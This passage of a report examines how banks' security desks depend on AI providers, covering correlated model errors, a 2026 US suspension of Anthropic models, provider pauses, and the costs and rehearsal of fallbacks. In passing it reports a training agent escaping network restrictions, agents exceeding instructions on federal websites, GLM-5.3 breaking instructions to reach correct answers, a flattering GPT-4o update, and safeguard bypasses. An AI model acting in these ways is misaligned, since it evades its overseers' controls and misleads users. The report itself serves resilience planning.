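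A standard formula converts a correlation, r, into the number of independent opinions that n models are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Claude and Gemini together are worth 1.15 independent forecasters if their correlation is 0.74, and 1.8 if it is 0.12. Large panels can have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models estimating quantities, which makes 30 of them worth about 1.65 independent forecasters.

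*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) offers the most useful comparison for a bank choosing a second model. It tested models on judging which of two answers was better. Frontier models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download, was only 0.07. Using a frontier model from another company therefore added very little independence, while using an open-weight model added a lot. However, the open-weight judges were less accurate, and the most varied panel did not always give the most accurate vote.

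### Bank runs in simulation

Similar models can also cause trouble when the right choice depends on what others do. In a bank run, for example, withdrawing money makes sense only if everyone else does it. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. They compared language models with simple learning algorithms like those common in automated trading.

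The learning algorithms all withdrew, even when the fund was healthy enough to survive and they would have done better by staying. They learned by trial and error that staying invested sometimes paid nothing, whereas withdrawing always paid a little. Each loss lowered the value they placed on staying, until they all left.

The language models never withdrew from a healthy fund. When the fund's health was middling, where economic theory allows either a run or no run, they split unpredictably, even though they were identical and had the same instructions. Each had made its own prediction about what the others would do. When the researchers gave each model a slightly different private hint about the fund's health, their decisions became more alike. The hints had no effect on the learning algorithms.

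The fund was stylised, so the results can't show how real treasury departments would behave. But they do suggest that market shares alone can't show whether banks would act together in a panic. Many banks using the same language model would not necessarily do so, and giving them different information would not necessarily make them act differently. A supervisor would have to test the systems in the situation it is worried about.

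### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose the fictional bank's desk asks two models whether each security alert is dangerous or harmless, and each model is wrong on 10% of difficult alerts. Because there are only two possible answers, the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. The desk wants to know how often the models are wrong when they agree.

| How the models' errors are related | q | Share of alerts on which they disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
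|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Correlation of 0.07 (frontier with open-weight judges) | 16% | 17% | 2.0% |
| Correlation of 0.42 (frontier judges from different companies) | 48% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Nearly the same errors | 80% | 4% | 8.3% |

If two models made errors independently, relying on their agreement would cut the desk's error rate from 10% to about 1%. With two frontier models, it might only halve the rate. The correlations come from judging written answers, so they are only a proxy for those in security work. Even so, models that share more errors should also agree more often there, and their agreement should be weaker evidence that they are right.

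A weaker model can be the better second opinion. If the open-weight model is wrong on 20% of alerts, twice as often as the frontier model, and the correlation between their errors is still 0.07, then 3.8% of the answers they agree on are wrong, compared with 5.3% when the second opinion comes from another frontier model. But the two models disagree on 24% of alerts instead of 10%, so a team already dealing with an intruder would have to review about 140 more out of every 1,000.

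*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports this kind of checking, arguing that agreement between separately trained models can be a good test of an answer if their errors are sufficiently unrelated. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that having different vendors is weak evidence of independence, since vendors train on overlapping data and sometimes build on the same base models. It recommends measuring the correlation between the models' errors and remeasuring it whenever a model changes. The desk could do this with the same past alerts it uses to test its fallback, giving extra weight to the unusual ones.

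Unanimous answers can also be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), the eight candidate answers to each medical question all agreed more than half the time across three test sets, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the system to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Giving the system retrieved evidence against the verdict overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong verdicts and 3% to 6% of the right ones. If a desk has a few minutes, checking an independent record, such as the log of what a suspect machine sent, may help more than asking a third model.

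The desk also has to decide whether it wants the second model as a replacement during outages or as a check on the main model. The best replacement ranks alerts much as the main model does, so that staff can carry on as before, but that similarity makes it less useful as a check. One backup is unlikely to be ideal for both jobs, and a desk that chose its backup by comparing uptime figures will not know which job the model can do.

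## When the incident itself cuts off the AI provider

Estimates based on ordinary outages assume that a bank's emergencies are unrelated to its AI providers' failures. Banks know this kind of assumption can be wrong because they face **wrong-way risk**, in which their exposure to a party grows as that party becomes more likely to fail.

Suppose a bank lends money to a hotel company on a small island and pays a local insurer to guarantee the loan. In any year, the hotel company has a 5% chance of defaulting and the insurer has a 2% chance of failing. If the two risks are unrelated, both companies fail in the same year about once in 1,000 years. But the insurer has guaranteed loans to most of the island's hotels, so a bad hurricane could ruin both companies. If the insurer fails in 40% of the years in which the hotel company defaults, the bank loses its money about once in 50 years. The insurer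 still fails in only 2% of years overall, so the bank could not have seen this danger in the insurer's record.

An AI provider's published uptime has the same limitation. A bank desk that loses its model on a quiet afternoon falls behind with its work. The desk needs the model much more when an AI system is helping intruders move through the bank's network, but that is also when the provider or a government may be deciding whether to switch the model off.

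### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had no such filter for cybersecurity, and only vetted partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Those partners could upgrade immediately from Mythos Preview, which banks had been using since April, and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by then, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

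Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from both models. The order used export controls, which normally restrict sales of goods and technology abroad, but it also applied inside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for customers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

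The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The access service, which checks who each customer is, could not separate the customers the order barred from the rest.

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. This limited the damage for security teams outside Glasswing, because Fable 5 had already been passing their cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners lost more, though they should have been able to return to Mythos Preview if it was among the unaffected models. Neither of Anthropic's two main statements on the suspension mentions it.

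Partners had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test defenses for their systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, expected the halt to leave them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Two days after the order, more than 100 executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift it, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". These statements are good evidence of delay and frustration, but the executives wrote too early to know the consequences, and neither they nor Gloster cited an attack that succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos.

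Some customers may have lost access to Fable 5 without knowing they used it. Greenberg Traurig warns about software that automatically adopts a provider's latest model. Such a tool could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June and stopped working on 12 June, even though its previous model was still running.

### Whether the order was justified

The Commerce Department acted after another company reported that it could get past the model's safeguards, according to *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (Arab News, 2026). Anthropic later identified the company as Amazon. The safeguards were meant to keep the model's hacking abilities from the general public, so a way around them could in principle have given those abilities to anyone with an account. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration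 worried that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might misuse advanced models.

Officials could also cite Anthropic's own statement in April that Mythos was too risky to distribute widely. Some of the critics quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought the company had little reason to complain when a government believed it. The government may have sought a voluntary withdrawal before issuing an order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

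Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company considered the weakness narrow, and in its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. It argued that all safeguards have some weaknesses, so recalling models for narrow ones would stop every provider from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

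Those comparisons warrant caution because Anthropic ran them itself while it was losing business. However, it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and it reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government's side is harder to assess. Officials partly relented after two weeks, but Wingrove and Metz could not establish what the officials had required of Anthropic.

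Anthropic's best argument is awkward for responders, because if several companies' models had the same ability, the government could have been consistent by restricting all of them. In the same fortnight, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request. This was milder, since it delayed a release and took nothing away from existing customers. But a bank that pairs an Anthropic model with an OpenAI one still depends on one government for access to both.

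### The staged return

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to everyone | Available to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone |
| 26 June | Still suspended | Government approves its return to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls, while talks continue on access for other partners |
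| 1 July | Returns on Anthropic's own services | Anthropic announces that it has restored access |

Bove reports that the group approved on 26 June consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. They waited about two weeks, plus however long Anthropic took to reconnect them. Glasswing partners in other countries waited longer. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also waited longer, because Anthropic restored its own services first. On some subscriptions, customers could use only half of their weekly allowance for Fable 5 until 7 July.

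Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A team that used Fable 5 to repair software would have needed to test it again before relying on it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. But the Commerce Department could reimpose them if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, Sobhan reports. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". A European bank's access to its best security tool may therefore depend on an agreement between an American company and the American government.

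### Five routes to losing a provider

Responders can lose an AI provider in five ways: a government order, a pause or recall by the provider, a flaw or compromise in the model, a surge in demand, or a dispute over terms. An AI-caused incident makes some of these more likely than others.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is the clearest recent example of a provider stopping its own work for safety reasons, although it was not a customer outage. On 20 September an AI agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with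 tools, until it had closed the gap and retested the system. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that news of the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. By 24 October OpenAI had overhauled its security and resumed training, Reuters reports.

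An earlier pause is a closer test of what a provider does in an emergency. OpenAI halted development of new models for two weeks over the summer after a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the most severe event the company had seen, yet OpenAI kept selling its existing models. This is only one case, but it counts against the idea that a provider will automatically withdraw its products when one of its models causes harm.

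Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new rules require monitoring software to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. If a provider applied the same rule to a model that customers use, an incident desk could lose access to it about an hour after the first sign of trouble.

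Providers have recalled models from customers on a smaller scale. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and restored the previous version. Customers lost little because they still had a working model, but a provider that discovers a dangerous fault may not have an older version without it.

A flaw can also make a model less useful while it stays in service, as happened with the new filter on Fable 5. Anthropic's plan for future weaknesses could have a bigger effect. Its example of the most severe weakness is one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems, and Anthropic intends to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Those countermeasures would presumably include stricter filters, which are likely to block some legitimate security work as well.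 An attack on banks could therefore lead the model to refuse requests from the people defending them.

If an attacker tampered with the model itself, the desk would have to stop using it even though it still answered every request. There is no well-known case of this at a major AI provider. The nearest precedent is CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which was an accident.

The evidence on surges in demand is better, although it doesn't come from emergencies. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". API customers got full access, but most subscribers would have to pay extra after 22 June. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes that plan to worries about computing capacity. From 20 July Anthropic instead included the model in its more expensive subscriptions, which Willison attributes to competition from OpenAI.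 If competition could lead Anthropic to relax the limit, it presumably had some capacity it could move from other uses. A real emergency could be harder to manage, since customers switching from a failed provider might overload another within minutes.

Some public bodies have already lost access to AI models because of disputes over terms. The US Defense Department wanted to be able to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Defense Department declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Under that designation, the armed forces had to stop using its models and contractors could not use them on government contracts, according to Kahn. Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court.

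In this dispute the customer cut off the supplier, but the people who used the tool had no more say than if Anthropic had left. A contractor's security team that relied on Claude for defence work had to find something else, even though the model still worked. By late June the government was allowing some federal agencies to use Mythos 5, so such a ban may have exceptions when the need is great enough.

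An AI-caused incident would probably increase the chance of a government order, a pause, a discovered flaw or a surge in demand. Disputes between governments and providers depend more on politics, although a war could cause one if a government wanted to use a model in ways its provider refused to allow. In none of these cases did responders lose their provider during an AI-caused emergency. The June order came closest, but officials were responding to a reported weakness rather than an attack under way. During an attack, they would have stronger reasons both to switch the model off and to keep it available to defenders.

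### A 72-hour incident

Suppose an AI-caused incident keeps the fictional bank's desk busy for 72 hours. As before, *p* is the share of time that the main provider is down, and *q* is the chance that the backup is also down when the main provider is down.

expected joint downtime = 72 hours × p × q

The values for an incident in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Conditions | p | q | Expected joint downtime |
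|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with independent failures | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6 seconds |
| Ordinary, with a common cause behind a tenth of downtime | 0.5% | 10.4% | 2 minutes |
| AI-caused incident | 5% | 50% | 1.8 hours |
| AI-caused incident, with a backup less exposed to the same causes | 5% | 10% | 22 minutes |

In the third row, p is ten times its ordinary value and q is 100 times its value for independent failures, so joint downtime is 1,000 times as long. The larger increase, in q, represents the possibility that one event, such as an order covering every model with a certain ability, removes both the main provider and the backup.

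The desk should prepare to go three days without either provider, even though the average gap is only 1.8 hours and it can go four hours without sorting alerts. Short failures scattered over the three days might never stop the desk for long, but an order or a recall could easily last for the whole incident, as the June suspension would have done. An average of 1.8 hours would then mean a 1 in 40 chance of having neither provider for all 72 hours and a 39 in 40 chance of never losing both.

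The June suspension also shows how much q depends on what the desk will accept as a backup. For a team that could do its work with Opus 4.8 or a general OpenAI model, q was close to zero, since both stayed available. A team that needed a specialist security model could have used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, but only if OpenAI had already vetted the team. For many teams, q may therefore have depended more on whether they had applied in the spring than on technology.

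### The cost of withdrawing a model that others need

Dependence can also keep a dangerous model in service. Withdrawing a model does more harm when more responders rely on it, so an authority may hesitate to do so even when the model is causing damage.

Suppose a regulator believes that leaving a faulty model running for another week carries a 10% chance of $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. Withdrawing the model would cost each bank that relies on it $1 million. If 50 banks rely on it, withdrawal costs $50 million and is clearly worthwhile. If 200 banks do, withdrawal costs $200 million, and a regulator comparing the two sums would leave the model running, even though it is just as risky.

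If each of the 200 banks has a fallback that reduces its loss to $200,000, withdrawing the faulty model costs them $40 million in total, and the regulator can go ahead. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the banks whom the model would otherwise have harmed. A bank that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on its fallback, which is one reason to consider rules.

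In June, customers put pressure on the government within two days, when the executives' letter arrived. Anthropic stressed in its own objection that the order recalled a product used by "hundreds of millions of people". The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets interpreted the reversal as a response to industry criticism and to fears that foreign rivals would catch up, though that was not the official explanation. Authorities may also hesitate for reasons unrelated to responders. When reporters asked about AI risks in September, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because of its lead over China.

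However, the government did withdraw the models, which suggests that reluctance has limits. It also acted unusually early, three days after Fable 5 became available and before many organisations could have built essential work around it. Withdrawing a model that hundreds of incident desks had used every night for a year would be a much harder decision.

Authorities can reduce the harm from a cutoff by letting defenders keep access to a model when everyone else loses it. The approvals of 26 June did roughly this, but they took two weeks. For a 72-hour incident, officials would need a list of defenders ready beforehand, and Anthropic would need a way to identify those customers within hours.

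### When a crisis improves access

Some responders, though, would probably get better service in a crisis than on an ordinary day. Banks use the term *right-way risk* for cases like this, where a party becomes more dependable as the exposure to it grows.

Providers have already put defenders first. Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview two months before the public had any model of that class. By June, Anthropic was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Defenders were also the first to regain access after the suspension. Security teams can now apply for vetted access to Mythos 5.2 and other models, so Anthropic should know more about who its defenders are than it did on 12 June.

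A provider could also free up computing capacity for responders by making other customers wait. If it has paused training for safety reasons, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, it could also use some of the idle chips to serve responders. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to offer Fable 5 more widely, which is the same trade-off outside a crisis. It is uncertain how quickly a provider could switch chips from training to answering requests, but it would have strong commercial and political reasons to try.

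If attackers are using the provider's model, their requests pass through its machines, so the provider may have information that no other responder has. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that unfold over many requests. It could close the attackers' accounts, and investigators could learn from the records what the attackers had tried. The bank's own logs would cover only what had reached its systems. Depending on the same company as the attackers could then be an advantage for the bank.

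These arguments are strongest for a threat that builds up over weeks and for customers the provider already knows. They apply less well to a small bank or a hospital that has never applied for vetted access. Foreign defenders could be worse off still, as they were in June, when the government's first approvals covered only American organisations. The provider's goodwill also cannot restore a model that a government has banned or that the provider itself considers dangerous.

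A provider that has switched off a model can still help with an investigation, because it has its records and engineers. It could, for example, tell a bank which accounts had been attacking the bank's systems. To get that help outside office hours, the bank needs the name and telephone number of someone at the provider who can act on a call, stored somewhere other than in the AI tool.

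## Building and testing a fallback

A bank can choose among six kinds of fallback, and the easiest to set up tend to have the most in common with its main AI tool.

### Six kinds of fallback

The desk can switch to an older model from the same provider in seconds by changing a setting. Beforehand, it should test its instructions on that model and find out when the provider plans to retire it. An older model often costs less but is usually somewhat worse. Requests still go through the same access service, so this option helps only when the fault or ban affects one model.

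The desk could also buy the same model through another cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, for example. The bank would need a separate account and usage limit with the second seller, and would need to check that the features its software relies on work there. Switching takes minutes, the answers should be almost the same and the price is usually similar. This protects the desk if the provider's access service or one cloud fails, but not if the model itself has a fault.

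A second AI provider covers more and takes more preparation. Tauschek advises firms to test the backup on real prompts. They should check that it returns answers in the format their other software expects, can operate the same tools and processes data in a permitted country. They should also keep its accounts, contracts and capacity active. A *gateway*, a program that passes each request to a chosen provider, can then switch to the backup within seconds. The gateway also needs a backup, because every request depends on it.

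An open-weight model on the bank's own machines keeps working when an outside company fails or a government orders that company to stop. The bank has to buy suitable machines, keep the model up to date and employ people who can run it. If the model is already loaded, it can take over in seconds, but starting it from scratch takes longer. Running its own model is usually the bank's most expensive option, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

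Simpler software includes fixed rules, such as one that flags any account that logs in from two countries within an hour. It is cheap, starts immediately and is easy to check. But rules miss attacks nobody has thought to write a rule for, and somebody has to keep them up to date.

Trained people can handle unfamiliar cases, but slowly. They need a written procedure, access to the raw logs, a rota and a way to reach one another that doesn't depend on the failed systems. They also need practice, because staff who have spent a year approving a model's rankings may have forgotten how to produce their own.

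A desk can use different fallbacks for different jobs. The fictional bank can queue checks on its payment code, since those can wait three days. It can draft customer notices from standard templates. Only alert sorting needs a replacement within the hour, perhaps a second model at first, then rules and people if that fails.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the overall gap. For each of the best open-weight models, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to a bank that won't use a Chinese model or isn't allowed to.

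The gap is larger in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put two slightly older open models four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

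These figures may overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A bank's own alerts are also private, so the larger gap may be a better guide to what its desk would experience.

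A downloaded model also falls further behind while the bank uses it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. If a bank takes three months to test and approve it, the model will be about five months behind when it enters service.

A gap in months doesn't measure how many alerts the weaker model would get wrong. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), either kind of model can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and sorting an alert takes minutes. But Mozilla promotes open-source software, and its estimate relies on the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, which is a low standard for a desk deciding which machines to isolate.

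GLM-5.3 is capable enough for serious security work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which it built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users, for about $1,000 per attack. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, and they present this mainly as a danger. Weak safeguards could also help a desk, since the model should be less likely to refuse to analyse malicious code. Attackers can use it too, and nobody can withdraw it from them during an emergency.

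### Six fallbacks and three past events

Each of the three events in this table made a different main tool unavailable. We assume the desk's main tool was a model running in northern Virginia for the Amazon outage, Mythos 5 for the US government's order, and Claude Opus 5 for the September outages.

| Fallback | Amazon outage, October 2025 | US order, June 2026 | AI outages, 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
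| Older model, same provider | No, if it ran in the same region | Opus 4.8 worked but was less capable; unknown for Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 failed too; some other models recovered within about two hours |
| Same model, another cloud | Probably, if signing in did not depend on Amazon | No | Unknown |
| Second provider | ChatGPT had problems too; unknown for others | Yes for general models; only vetted teams could use a specialist one | Grok failed; ChatGPT worked for 80 minutes, then failed for some users; OpenAI's API may have kept working |
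| Open-weight model on own machines | Yes, if alerts could still reach it | Yes, but less capable | Yes |
| Simpler software | Yes, if it ran on the bank's machines | Yes for known attacks, but not for finding new flaws | Yes for known attacks |
| Trained people | Yes, if they could reach one another | Yes, but much slower | Yes, but slower |

Most of the uncertainty is about what providers have in common. Customers who use Claude through Amazon or Google can't tell from Anthropic's brief explanation in September whether the fault would have affected their service. A second provider may also share a dependency with the first. ChatGPT had problems during the Amazon outage, as Tauschek notes, although OpenAI's main compute supplier at the time was Microsoft. A desk that had switched from a model on Amazon's cloud to ChatGPT might have gained nothing.

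The order of June 2026 is the hardest case for a team that needed Mythos. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models of early summer were about as good at security work as the closed models of the winter, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A team could have used one of these open-weight models for much of its work, but probably not for finding subtle chains of flaws, which was what had made Mythos valuable. For defenders, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published that June in the security newsletter Risky Business News, was therefore premature in concluding that restricting models like Mythos no longer made much difference.

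The bottom three rows look best partly because all three events began outside the bank. A fire in the bank's server room would destroy its downloaded model without affecting any AI provider. An intruder with an administrator's password might switch the model off or change its instructions. The fallback therefore needs its own passwords and a part of the network separate from the systems it helps to defend.

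### What a fallback costs

AI models are now cheap enough to use that most of the cost of a fallback is keeping it ready. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, estimates that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the price of frontier ones.

The fictional bank can compare three options under these assumptions:

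- The desk receives 2,000 alerts on an ordinary day and 20,000 a day during an attack.
- Each alert needs 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.
- The backup model costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, the price that Willison (2026) reports for both Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.
- A day of staff time costs $800.

Each alert then costs 3 cents, and a 72-hour attack costs $1,800 in model use.

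| Fallback | Yearly cost of readiness | What the bank pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider | About $13,000 | 15 staff days of upkeep and 2,000 test alerts a month |
| Open-weight model on one server | $250,000 | A $500,000 server replaced every four years, $25,000 for power and space, and half an engineer's time at $100,000 |
| Rules and trained people | About $42,000 | Two days of practice for 21 people and 10 days spent updating the rules |

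At five minutes an alert, sorting 20,000 alerts a day by hand would take 208 people working eight-hour shifts. The rules would cut that to 21 people if they can group or discard nine out of ten alerts as repeats.

The server costs about $237,000 a year more than the second provider. In the illustrative figures for an AI-caused incident, a less exposed backup cuts the chance of having neither model for the whole 72 hours from 1 in 40 to 1 in 200. If the bank expects such an incident once every five years, the server prevents a three-day gap in 0.4% of years. The server therefore pays for itself only if three days without either model would cost the bank more than about $59 million ($237,000 divided by 0.4%).

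A large bank that had to stop payments could lose that much. A medium-sized one with well-rehearsed staff might not, and the rehearsals cost a sixth as much as the server. For most banks, it probably makes sense to pay for rehearsals before the server.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the bank also used the server for everyday work, only part of its cost would count toward the fallback, though staff would have to clear that work off it in an emergency. Renting a machine only when needed would be far cheaper, but one might not be available when the bank needed it. The $13,000 for the second provider does not guarantee capacity either. Reserving enough for 20,000 alerts a day could cost much more, but without a reservation the bank might be competing with every other customer that had just switched.

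### Switching over, step by step

The fictional desk might divide its one-hour limit into 5 minutes to detect a failure, 10 to decide, 15 to switch and 15 to check the results, with 15 to spare.

The desk should detect failures itself rather than wait for the provider's status page. On 3 September, OpenAI posted its first notice 15 minutes after its fault began, three times the desk's allowance. Tauschek recommends sending regular test requests to the exact models, regions and functions a firm uses. The monitoring software should raise an alarm about slow or badly formed answers and exhausted usage limits, as well as outright errors.

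The desk should set a rule for switching before a crisis, such as three failed tests within five minutes. Software can apply that rule to a plain outage. It should also stop sending requests to the failed model, because repeated attempts slow the provider's recovery and may tie up the bank's own systems. Engineers call this a *circuit breaker*. If staff suspect someone has tampered with the model, a person has to decide whether to switch, since error counts may look normal.

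Moving work to a fallback is harder for an AI agent than for a chatbot because, as Tauschek points out, a failed request may interrupt several minutes of work and leave changes half-finished. An agent might have isolated four of seven infected machines when the provider went down. If the only record of that was in the provider's system, the fallback would have to start again. The desk should keep its own copy of instructions, results and completed steps. It should also design actions so that repeating them does no harm. Isolating a machine twice changes nothing, but resetting a password twice could lock out an employee who has just received a new one.

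The fallback also needs permissions. It should have its own passwords, prepared in advance, because reusing the main model's would be a mistake if that model might be compromised. The desk should cancel the main model's passwords. It is sensible to let the fallback read logs immediately but isolate machines only after staff have checked its first answers.

That check can start with a few dozen old alerts whose correct ranking is known, then move to a sample of the new ones. It should cover both the model's answers and how it reached them. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in some tests by the security company Irregular. A desk that looked only at the final answers could have missed this.

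Switching back to the main model needs as much care as switching away from it. Claude had new errors about 17 hours after its March outage began, and Fable 5 came back from its suspension with a filter that flagged more harmless requests. The desk could run both models side by side for a few hours, compare their rankings and move work back in stages. It also has to make sure the main model doesn't repeat jobs the fallback has finished.

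### When the model still answers

A model can get worse without producing any errors, which engineers call *silent degradation*. The provider may have updated the model, tightened a filter or moved requests to a smaller version. Attackers may also have learned to get past a model that hasn't changed. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) warns that a bank's fraud model can deteriorate within months without setting off an internal alarm. In its survey, 35% of respondents named continuous monitoring as the hardest risk to manage with outside AI vendors, more than any other answer.

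The share of alerts that the model marks as dangerous is a poor warning sign during an attack, because the alerts have changed. Testing the model on a fixed set of old alerts is more useful. Suppose the desk sends the model 100 old alerts a day that are known to be dangerous, and it normally misses 5 of them. An alarm set to go off at 11 or more misses would do so by chance alone about once every three months.

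If the model starts missing 10% of dangerous alerts, this test has a 42% chance of catching the change on any given day. On average the desk would take two or three days to notice, which could be most of a 72-hour incident. With 400 old alerts a day and an alarm at 31 misses, the chance of catching the same change within a day would exceed 90%, and false alarms would be about as rare as with the current test. The larger test would cost about $24 a day at the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which is twice that of the backup model.

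The desk needs to add recent attacks to the set regularly. Otherwise a model could keep scoring well while missing newer methods.

### Who can stop a failing model

Noticing that a model has got worse helps little if nobody on duty has the authority to switch it off. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a bank has to assign this authority before an incident, because a model can repeat the same fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern.

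The most quoted evidence on whether banks have done so is the same Wolters Kluwer survey, which covered 230 US banking professionals in April 2026. Respondents worked at banks of all sizes, and about 61% were directors or more senior. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, asked in which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. Reporting AI failures to regulators got 38% of the answers, and *kill-switch protocols* (procedures for shutting a model down) got 34%.

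Those two answers add up to 72%. Wolters Kluwer's press release (2026) said the 34% had reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker then ran an article by Crosman (2026) headlined *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The survey question doesn't support either wording. Respondents had to name their weakest area even if all four were strong, and could choose only one even if their bank had no plans at all. If everyone had answered at random, these two areas would have got 50% between them.

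The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that bank staff worry more about stopping and reporting a failing model than about compensating customers or preparing for attacks. It does not show how many banks lack a way to stop a failing model. Whether a bank's kill switch is usable may also depend on having a fallback, since a night manager with nothing to replace a suspect model has a strong reason to leave it running.

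### Rehearsing the switch

A bank can test its fallback by taking the main model out of a live workflow. Ticong suggests that employees should be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers. The desk could start on a quiet afternoon and keep the main model running in the background, with its answers hidden, so that staff can compare them afterwards and restore the model if something goes wrong. The desk should record how long the switch took, how many rankings changed, how quickly the backlog cleared and how the return to the main model went.

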